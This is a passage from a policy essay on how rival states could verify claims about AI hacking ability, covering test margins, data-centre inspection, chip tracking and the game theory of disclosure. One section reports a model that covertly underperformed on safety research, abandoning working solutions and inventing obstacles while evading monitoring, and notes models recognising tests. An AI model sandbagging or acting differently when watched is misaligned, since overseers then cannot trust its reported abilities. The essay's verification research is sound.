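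Testers allow for what they cannot afford to try by adding a safety margin, a gap between the score they will accept and the ability they want to rule out. To allow for A spending a hundred times as much as the test did, B would have to add 33 percentage points to the measured rate. B could then accept "no more than 10" only if the model's true rate at 100 million tokens was below about 17 percent. A score of 3 out of 20 is not precise enough to show that, so B would need a test with more attacks.

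The size of the margin is partly guesswork. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed improvements that developers make after the main stage of training, such as better prompting and access to tools. Most raised benchmark scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Anthropic's first policy on dangerous capabilities, also from 2023, set its buffer at about six times the effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. None of these figures came from attacks on hardened networks.

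A margin for better tools does not account for a model that performs below its ability. A could have trained it to do so, but this may also happen when nobody intended it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the instructions described the work as safety research, and about 16 percent when they described it as research on making models more capable.

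The drop coincided with signs that the model had ethical doubts about the task, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap. A test in which one state's model breaks into another state's networks might well raise similar doubts, and A could honestly report a low score without knowing why it was low.

Models are also getting better at recognising tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reported more signs than before of the model recognising that it was being evaluated. A sealed network with no internet access and no real employees is probably fairly easy to recognise as a test. Testers can vary the instructions and the test environment to see whether the score changes. If it does, B should use the highest score and widen its margin.

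B could also compare the model's hacking with its general software skills, since GLM-5.3's hacking ability seems to have grown out of its software skills. If A's model wrote software as well as the best public models but failed on every network, B would have good reason to suspect that A had suppressed its hacking ability.

This work normally depends on experts who read the record of a failed attack, change something and try again, but a double-blind test rules that out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI agents could do this inside the sealed machine, since the two states can wipe an agent's memory afterwards. B would have to load its best methods for improving a model into that agent and trust the seal to keep them from A. Even with perfect security, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements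 About AI Development*, doubt that today's tests are good enough to establish many important properties of a model.

### Matching the tested model to the running model

Even if B accepts the score and the margin, A could still use a different model for its real operations. To detect that, B needs to know which weights A's data centres run day to day.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, divide the inspection of data centres into four checks. B must confirm that A's chips did the work A declares, that this work follows the agreed rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared data centres. If A wanted to cheat, it would exploit the weakest check, so the inspection is only about as good as that check.

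The most detailed design for the declared data centres comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It works like this:

1. A's chips stand in groups of a few hundred, and each group has one monitored network connection to the outside.
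2. A network tap, a device that copies traffic as it goes by, hashes everything on that connection. Its circuits do only this job, and nobody can reprogram them.
3. The hashes leave the building on an optical fibre that splits in two, so A and B receive the same signal. A recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and so confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
4. A stores the traffic and lists which hashes belong to which jobs.
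5. B later picks some hashes at random. A feeds the matching traffic into a sealed room inside its own data centre.
6. Three sets of computers in that room, one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one that a third party trusts, check the traffic against the hashes and rerun the model's calculations.
7. If all three agree, the room releases a short verdict. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the states investigate.

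In the rerun, the computers use the weights that B tested, which they identify by hash. If the output has the same words as the stored traffic, A used those weights, because a stronger model would have produced different words.

Because chips round differently, even an honest rerun can produce different words. Cankaya argues that an exact rerun is possible if A records the type of chip, the exact weights, the way it split the work among chips, the software versions and the number of requests the chips handled together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. A less exact approach is to accept small differences, but A could then hide information in them.

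A small number of random checks can detect large-scale cheating. If 3,000 random checks find nothing false, B can be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.1 percent of the work was false, however large the data centre. Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day.

For hacking, 0.1 percent of that fleet's work is 17 million requests a day, so if one attack takes 1,000 requests, A could hide 17,000 attacks a day. To have a 95 percent chance of catching 20 hidden attacks, B would need about 2.5 million checks. That is only 0.015 percent of the day's work, so the checks would take little computing, but they would also raise false alarms. If a technical fault spoils one in 100,000 reruns of honest work, the checks would produce about 25 false mismatches alongside three real ones.

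Cankaya recognises this difficulty and wants the two states to agree in advance on steps for determining whether a mismatch comes from error or malice. The draft does not specify those steps.

Inspectors can also check a computer's memory by asking for random pieces of the data that A says it holds and timing the reply. A machine reads its own memory in about 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching data from another machine takes one or two microseconds, so a late reply suggests that the data was somewhere else. Nobody has yet shown that this timing test works over a data centre's network. Inspectors can also fill the memory with random data, as in a proof of erasure, to leave no room for an undeclared model. This takes tens of minutes for a whole group of chips, plus hours for the group's built-in drives.

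These methods show which weights were used for the work, but not which agent software. A can run the agent software on ordinary computers elsewhere and have it send requests to the approved model. B's test covered only one set of agent software, and A may have written a better one since.

### Accounting for the chips

B can add up how busy the chips were to find out whether the declared data centres did anything else. Power sensors on the servers show when chips are running, but not how much useful arithmetic they do. A chip may achieve anywhere from less than 1 percent to around 90 percent of its theoretical speed, depending on the job and the software.

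Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that B assume A works efficiently and calculate how many hours the declared work should have taken. Suppose 10,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second, run for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours. A declares one training run of $3\times10^{25}$ operations. If a well-run job reaches 50 percent of a chip's top speed, the run should have taken

$$\frac{3\times10^{25}}{10^{15}\times3600\times0.5}\approx16.7\text{ million chip-hours}.$$

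The other 7.3 million hours could have produced a secret model trained with about $1.3\times10^{25}$ operations, or A's engineers may have reached only 35 percent, which would explain the whole gap. To tell these apart, B could compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern the declared job should produce. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the inspectors could help A run its jobs efficiently, although that would give A some know-how. A could also account for spare hours by declaring jobs it never ran, so B would have to rerun random parts of the declared work.

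To find undeclared data centres, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and a state can spread training over many sites. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Servers around the world could also roughly locate a chip by timing its replies to their signals, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

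Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample of the ones a state has declared. If A declared 500,000 chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, inspectors who checked 150 random serial numbers would find at least one chip missing 95 percent of the time. This check would not detect chips that A smuggled in or made at a secret factory, because A never declared them.

For those, B depends on insiders and spying. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, rewards for whistleblowers, and interviews, as well as ordinary intelligence work. Large projects are hard to keep secret. The published papers credit 287 contributors at OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 at Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 at Google for Gemini. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance of revealing a secret in a given year, a project with 287 people would have a 94 percent chance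 of leaking. For a team of 20 the chance would be 18 percent, and an intelligence service would choose those 20 carefully. As AI does more of the engineering, such teams will get even smaller.

### Where the proposals disagree

The four proposals all expect inspection of large data centres to become workable, but they differ on how soon and by what means.

| Proposal | What could start soon | What needs longer |
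|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors counting chips, immediately | Most other methods, after years of research |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes and interviews, with little preparation | Monitoring devices and chip features, which states could evade until research advances |
| Harack and colleagues | Devices outside the chips, perhaps after several months of focused work | Rules for data centres within a few years; new chip features after several years |
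| Cankaya | Taps and sealed rooms, with a target of weeks or months | Cryptographic proofs in place of the sealed rooms |

Cankaya's schedule and the draft's cost limit are both design goals. The limit is 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally 1 percent. Baker and colleagues put the price of replacing four million H100 chips at $120 billion, so monitoring that fleet would have to cost at most $12 billion, and ideally $1.2 billion. They also warn that precise monitoring might need one device per chip, which would mean manufacturing and installing millions of devices.

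The proposals disagree most about chips. Baker and colleagues think that security features inside AI chips could eventually give the most precise evidence, but they doubt that current ones would withstand attack by a state. Cankaya wants researchers to stop trying to build complex chips that two rivals could both trust, and proposes that each side check the other's machines instead. Harack and colleagues think that either the enclaves already on the market or taps could work. Their plan also needs a neutral data centre that both states build and guard, whereas Cankaya's plan keeps all of A's data inside A's own buildings.

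Researchers are similarly split over taps. The links between chips carry terabytes a second, and Baker and colleagues say tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Cankaya's proposal avoids this by tapping only the outer connection, which carries mostly text. That suits a model answering requests, but a large training run may span the whole data centre, so the monitored group of chips would have to be just as large.

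Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three layers that could each cover every check, but concede that nobody knows how well these would work. Harack and colleagues consider them too unreliable to be the only basis for an agreement.

None of the technical methods works if A keeps inspectors out of its military and intelligence sites, where a secret hacking model would most likely be. Harack and colleagues note that armed forces may not want a rival to know where their chips are. They suggest inspecting data centres built in shipping containers, which the owner could then move somewhere secret. Baker and colleagues are less worried about revealing locations, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

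### Ten thousand hidden chips

Suppose that A hides 10,000 chips of the same class as NVIDIA's H100, which performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and keeps them busy at one-third of their top speed for a year:

$$10^4\times10^{15}\times\tfrac13\times(3.15\times10^7\text{ seconds})\approx10^{26}\text{ operations}.$$

Most leading companies no longer publish how much computing they use, so the best public figures are for models from 2023 to early 2025. The figures for DeepSeek and Meta come from applying the $6ND$ formula to the companies' reports, and the other two are Epoch AI estimates.

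| Model | Training operations | Time on the hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | $3.3\times10^{24}$ | 11 days |
| GPT-4 | $2\times10^{25}$ | 10 weeks |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | $3.8\times10^{25}$ | 4 months |
| Grok 3 | about $5\times10^{26}$ | nearly 5 years |

A year of computing on the hidden chips would have been enough to train any of these models except Grok 3. Training methods have also improved since then. If they have kept halving the computing needed every eight months, $10^{26}$ operations at the end of 2026 would achieve as much as $8\times10^{26}$ did at the end of 2024, which is more than Grok 3 used. The newest models have probably used even more, so A might not match the best public model with its hidden chips, but it could still train a formidable one.

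An inspector could easily miss 10,000 chips. NVIDIA shipped an estimated 2 to 2.5 million H100s in 2023 and 2024, so 10,000 is at most half a percent of the total. The chips would fill about 1,250 servers and draw around 13 megawatts before cooling, roughly what 10,000 American homes use. Drawing that much power at one site might attract attention, but A could divide the chips among 20 buildings that already use a lot of electricity.

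In this example, B's records would have to account for more than 99.5 percent of the chips to ensure that A could hide no more than 10,000. With an error of 2 percent, A could hide 40,000 or more.

### Why a hacking agent is harder to bound

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for months, but running one takes very few. If a model uses 100 billion weights for each token, and each weight takes about two operations, 20 attacks as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median one on Zero Energy need

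$$20\times(7.31\times10^7)\times(2\times10^{11})\approx3\times10^{20}\text{ operations}.$$

One H100-class chip working at a third of its top speed could do that much arithmetic in about ten days, although it would not have enough memory for the model. The three machines of eight B200 chips that could hold A's model would fit in one room. In a year, the 10,000 hidden chips could do about 350,000 times as much arithmetic as the 20 attacks need.

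Baker and colleagues designed their inspection for thousands of chips running for months, and a room with 24 chips is far below that scale. They accept that power sensors would miss a small deployment, because its power use could be within the measurement error, and that very few people would know about the deployment.

Some methods that would block secret training would not affect hacking. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the data that can leave a group of chips, so that the group can send out text but cannot exchange the far larger volumes that distributed training needs. A hacking agent could still work under that limit because it sends out text. Cankaya, who aims to catch A smuggling data past the taps by radio or through the power lines, says that keeping such leaks below kilobits a second is much more realistic than stopping them completely. At 100 bits a second, A could send 500,000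 tokens of attack commands out of a monitored building in about two days.

So B would do better to watch for strong models being trained than to look for every copy in use. If inspectors monitored all large training runs, and the weights stayed encrypted on monitored chips from the start, A could not move a copy to a hidden room. Baker and colleagues think taps and chip features might make this possible. Scher and Thiergart also suggest keeping the weights in one closely watched data centre.

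A could get around this plan in three ways. It may have trained a strong model before the inspectors arrived and kept a copy on a few hard drives. It may steal someone else's weights, which would involve no training. Or it may download a published model and improve it, as Muennighoff and colleagues did for mathematics in less than half an hour.

A therefore cannot credibly claim to have less ability than published weights provide. Anyone can download Kimi K3, which has completed a simulated attack on a company network, so no inspection of A's own training could support a claim that A lacks that ability. The least ability A can credibly claim rises whenever a company publishes a stronger model.

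Harack and colleagues expect the rules on data centres to become verifiable within a few years, but consider robust agreements on building cyberweapons infeasible because states can develop and store the weapons in secret. A hacking model resembles a data-centre project while A is training it, but once finished it can be stored in secret like a cyberweapon. An inspection that begins after the model is finished can limit what A trains next, but it cannot show that A doesn't already have something stronger.

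## Whether states would want to be seen

Even if engineers solved every problem described so far, and State A could prove anything it liked about its secret model without revealing the weights, A might still choose to prove nothing. The proof could help State B attack, use up an advantage, or start a race that A would rather avoid.

### Monitoring that helps an attacker

Arms races are expensive for both sides, yet rivals seldom agree to limit weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war. Fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, they argue, because a state can always let inspectors in.

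They build a mathematical model in which one state promises not to arm and the other watches. Let A be the state that promises and B the one that watches. In each period, a secret effort by A would succeed with probability $\lambda$, and if it hadn't yet succeeded, B would detect it with probability $\tau$. The effort costs $k$, success is worth $G$ to A, and $S$ is the most A could lose if B ended the agreement. Leaving out the discount for later payoffs, A keeps its promise if

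$$[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S\;\ge\;\lambda G-k.$$

Suppose $\lambda=0.2$, $G=100$, $k=2$ and $S=30$. The right side is 18, and the left side reaches 18 only when $\tau$ is at least 50 percent, so B needs inspections with at least a 50 percent chance of detection. Suppose also that any inspections with a better than 40 percent chance of detection would show B how to cripple A's forces. A will refuse them, and the two states will not reach an agreement, although both would be better off with one. If A's secret effort had only a 10 percent chance of success in each period, B would need only a 19 percent chance of detection, and they could agree.

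Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether A was cheating, the two states could always find an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. In their theory, states fail to reach agreements because inspectors would also pick up other information.

Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies could not find out by spying whether the programmes had ended, and in 2002 they concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes were continuing. Iraq's upper-bound claim was true, but it could not get others to believe it, and the United States invaded the next year.

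Coe and Vaynman note that warships should be easier to limit than cyberweapons of similar power, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships. A secret hacking model is harder to monitor than most weapons because it runs on the same chips as commercial AI, and its owner probably keeps it in an intelligence agency, next to many other secrets.

The theory is a much bigger obstacle to upper-bound claims than to lower-bound claims, because B must look everywhere to check an upper bound but can check a lower bound with one good test held far from any military base.

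Optimists reply that technology can separate the information B needs from the information A wants to protect. An article in Lawfare, an online magazine on law and national security, argues that cryptographic methods would let the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI treaty without revealing their secrets. Warhead inspectors have tried to do the same with information barriers. An article in War on the Rocks points out that rivals have reached arms control agreements even in tense times.

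Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, doubts in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that this would work against a determined state. Daley considers an agreement under which A declares its large training runs to B. Even a bare record of when chips were busy could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, especially if B combined it with satellite pictures and hiring data. Better AI would help B both to detect cheating and to draw these extra conclusions. A would then restrict the data, B would become less sure that A was complying, and B's politicians would demand more access.

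Some doubt always remains, and governments have to decide how much they will accept. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that no instrument could have determined either number. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

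### Which secrets are worth showing

Some military capabilities may stop working once an enemy knows about them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these clandestine capabilities and introduce them with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if the country is attacked, but doesn't tell anyone. A state can't deter anyone with such a capability while it stays hidden, but revealing it may soon make it useless. If the state only says that it has one, the enemy may not believe it.

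"Conceal or Reveal?" suggests that before revealing a capability, a state should ask whether it could replace the capability if it lost it, and how easily the enemy could counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had an electronic warfare programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING that was meant to disrupt Soviet military command. American officials kept it secret because it was irreplaceable and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, however, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence radio, to prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways of listening, and changing the radio procedures would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets.

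Green and Long (2020) predict in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states more often signal a secret capability when it can be duplicated and when they doubt that the rival can counter it.

By this rule, A should hide a flaw it has found in B's military network, because B could fix it in a day and A might not find another. A has more reason to show its general skill at finding flaws, because it can use that skill again and B can defend against it only by strengthening thousands of systems at once.

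Holmes (2020), a professor at the US Naval War College, makes a similar point in *Article Review 145*, where he criticises Green and Long for treating a capability and a piece of equipment as the same thing. He writes that a state can show it is able to sink ships at a certain distance while hiding the technical details of the missile. He adds that extreme secrecy also has a military drawback, because people who never get to practise with a weapon may use it badly.

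Green and Long also recommend deception. In the 1980s the United States apparently let Soviet spies learn that its stealth aircraft worked while misleading them about how. Deception does not suit a state that wants a rival to trust a test result, because each exposed deception gives the rival another reason to suspect the next test. Holmes warns that appearances can also mislead observers. Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns on deck and looked invincible, while the better American ships hid their missiles inside the hull and looked unimpressive, so people who could only look at the ships misjudged which were better.

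Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debated another danger, that technology spreads to other countries. This matters a great deal in AI, where RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that even a lead of a few months could be an important advantage. Chinese researchers would probably discover most American technical secrets eventually, but RAND does not accept that this makes sharing them harmless.

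### When silence looks like weakness

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality may have to disclose it. The same reasoning would apply to A if it could prove its model's score without losing anything and B knew it could.

Suppose A's system reliably breaks into 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 of the 20 networks. B thinks each score is equally likely, and A wants to look as strong as possible.

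1. If A stayed silent at every score, B would guess the average, 10. So if A's score is 12, 16 or 20, it does better by proving it.
2. B knows this, and concludes that a silent A has 0, 4 or 8. The average is now 4, so A does better by proving a score of 8.
3. Silence now means 0 or 4, with an average of 2, so A does better by proving a score of 4.
4. Only a score of 0 is left, and B treats silence as 0.

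If what economists call unravelling worked between states, a good enough test would force every state to reveal its strength, because its rivals would take a refusal as an admission of weakness.

The reasoning changes if the test that proves A's score also reveals something about A's methods. Suppose A values this loss at five points. When B's guess is 10, only scores of 16 and 20 are worth proving. B then takes silence to mean a score of 12 or less, with an average of 6, so a score of 12 is also worth proving, because $12-5=7$. The average for silence falls to 4. Proving a score of 8 would leave A with only 3, so A stays silent and the unravelling stops. B then can't tell whether a silent state has 0, 4 or 8.

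B may also not know what A wants. Suppose that there is an even chance that A wants to look weak, so that B won't feel threatened. Then A will hide a high score. It will also be silent about a low one, because it can't prove that it has nothing better. Among states that want to look weak, silence therefore covers all six scores. Among those that want to look strong, it covers only 0, 4 and 8. The average of these nine cases is

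$$\frac{(0+4+8+12+16+20)+(0+4+8)}{9}=8,$$

so B guesses 8 for a silent state instead of 0. A state with a score of 8 that wants to look strong gains nothing by proving it, and the unravelling stops again.

Real governments have several audiences, and a score that deters B might alarm an ally. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses companies that stay quiet because they are unsure what their audience wants. It cites research finding that the top business schools were the least likely to publicise their rankings, and that the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings didn't display them. A state that everyone already believes to be strong may likewise have little reason to prove it.

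A silent state also has a good excuse now, since no rival has a test that both sides would accept. If sealed hardware or cryptographic proofs become good enough, that excuse will disappear and silence will look worse. The pressure to offer proof would apply only to lower-bound claims, because B can't fault A for failing to prove an upper bound if nobody can prove one.

### A display that starts a race

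A hopes that a convincing display will make B more cautious, but B might respond by spending more on its own models. Suppose B thinks that it loses 20 units by being behind A, that it would have to spend 25 to try to catch up, and that it has a 50 percent chance of succeeding. The expected benefit of racing is $0.5\times20=10$, which is less than 25, so B doesn't race. After A demonstrates its system, B thinks that it loses 40 by being behind. B also now knows that such a system can be built, so it raises its estimated chance of success to 75 percent. The expected benefit is now $0.75\times40=30$, which is more than 25, so B races.

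Displays of AI are unusually likely to have this second effect, because other researchers have a better idea of where to look once they know that something is possible. Anthropic and OpenAI may already have given foreign governments such a hint when they announced cryptographic weaknesses in December.

Exaggerated claims can also set off an arms race. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing rockets like sausages, and many Americans came to believe there was a "missile gap". By late 1961 satellite pictures had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few intercontinental missiles, but the United States still greatly expanded its own missile force. A checkable upper bound on Soviet missiles would have suited Moscow better than the boast, although it would also have revealed how weak the Soviet force was.

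A report from CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, suggests revealing some secret capabilities so that rivals spend money on countermeasures. If B spends more on defending its networks, A may be content, since better defences don't threaten A. But B might spend the money on training a better attacking model instead.

The objection is that B may race regardless of what A shows. The United States and China already act as if falling behind would be dangerous. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in grave danger. So one more demonstration might change little. Daley also thinks agreements to share warnings are most plausible when neither side expects a small lead to last. A state that expects its lead to become permanent has no reason to warn its rival.

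### Strong, weak or vague

A lower-bound claim is most useful when A wants to deter B and B underestimates A, as long as A can demonstrate a general skill without revealing its particular attacks. It is much less useful if B already assumes the worst. After GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy, a rival would probably be unwise to assume that the US government can't match them, so Washington would gain little by proving that it can. A country with no famous AI company would gain more, because its rivals may doubt that it has such a system.

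An upper-bound claim is useful when B overestimates A's capabilities and is about to race or attack as a result. But A is least able to prove this kind of claim, and making it reveals A's weakness to B. A promise about future training may be easier to make credible, because inspectors can monitor data centres more easily than they can find a stored model.

Vagueness suits a state that wants two audiences to believe different things. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told the FBI that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the American reaction to his keeping inspectors out. He needed the United States to believe that Iraq was disarmed and Iran to doubt it. Vagueness also suits a state whose attacks depend on a handful of software flaws, because any demonstration would use some of them up. Most cyber operations are secret, so a state that says nothing doesn't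 look unusual.

If a rival is vague about what its AI can do, B has to plan for whatever it fears most, and will be quicker to blame that rival if a power grid fails during a crisis.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, blames the poor result partly on who attended. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

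More than two years passed before the next round of official talks. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart them. According to Semafor, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors". Washington and Beijing share that interest because criminals could use such models against either country, and pursuing it doesn't require either government to reveal what its own intelligence service can do.

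During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the US and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, and describes the one-page Chinese statement as light on details.

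Both texts included plans for another exchange in November, but neither government appears to have published any result from it by 5 December. The known outcome of that month's diplomacy came from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to the headline of a later article, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

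That understanding is about how armies use AI, so it gives neither country any evidence of what the other's models can do. It would also be very hard to check, because a person who approves every AI recommendation without reading it would look the same from outside as one who considers each one carefully.

Analysts disagree about the incident channel. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, interviewed Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. He said the channel doesn't require the two countries to trust each other first and "acknowledges the existence of shared vulnerabilities". Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought it would be easy to achieve but questioned whether the two countries would use it well. "In terms of actually dialling back competition, little will change," he said. Earlier hotlines give some support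 to his doubts. In 1999, after American planes had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

The channel might still be useful for claims about ability, because A could use it to send B a commitment to a secret finding. Neither government has proposed this.

### Proof, promises and doubters

The best-known Chinese argument for checkable claims this year is *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* by Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Dong (2026) complains that American companies and institutions set the standards for judging American models, then give access to chosen partners. To Beijing, this system appears to serve those companies' interests. Dong also concedes that a Chinese safety pledge without outside checks gives Washington "scant reassurance".

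Dong argues that the two countries should cooperate before they rebuild trust, the reverse of the order many people propose, because Cold War arms control used satellites and seismic instruments precisely so that neither side had to rely on the other's goodwill. Dong wants testing before release, including tests of whether a model can write attack code, and tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Dong accepts that verification won't take politics out of AI, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

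In September Dong's colleague Xiao Qian argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries can cooperate on practical matters while they compete. On the American side, another article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that the two countries share their methods of testing models for dangerous new abilities. That would be a big step towards a test that both accept, though it would not show how much of an ability each country has.

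The most detailed joint work is Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings Chinese and Western AI experts together, published on 24 November. Its twelve authors, Chinese and Western, look at how governments could turn their goals for AI into "concrete, checkable claims", and describe three approaches to checking them:

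- **Oversight-based verification** seems closest to audits, inspections and tests by people.
- **Proof-based verification** seems closest to cryptographic proofs.
- **Infrastructure-based verification** seems closest to evidence from chips and data centres.

Shih and colleagues present the three mechanisms as complementary, which makes sense because each leaves gaps. For instance, a cryptographic proof covers only the models A declares, while records from data centres may help reveal others. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and the researchers say governments and companies will have to do more research and testing before they find arrangements both countries can accept. The paper focuses on shared safety commitments, a much easier subject for two rivals than their ability to attack each other.

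Research on verification may be one of the safer things for rival states to do together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined four areas of research and judged verification mechanisms and shared protocols suitable. Joint work on testing for dangerous abilities is riskier because it can expose national security secrets. A partner could also plant a backdoor in equipment that the two build together. The paper mentions an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

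Sceptics think politics will get in the way long before technology does. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes that some earlier talks turned into "energetic airings of grievances" and that unrelated disputes derailed others. Chinese state media accuse Washington of using AI safety as cover for a blockade. American agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China denies this. Semafor reports that some American critics fear talks could backfire.

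No government has publicly offered a rival a checkable claim about the minimum or maximum cyber capability of its own AI. Governments have published tests of other people's models, such as CAISI's reports on Chinese ones. Companies have come closer to making such claims about themselves, as Anthropic did with its ledger of flaws. Governments might have made offers in secret, but the agreements that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 cover incidents, general risks and human control, and none lets either side test what the other's models can do.
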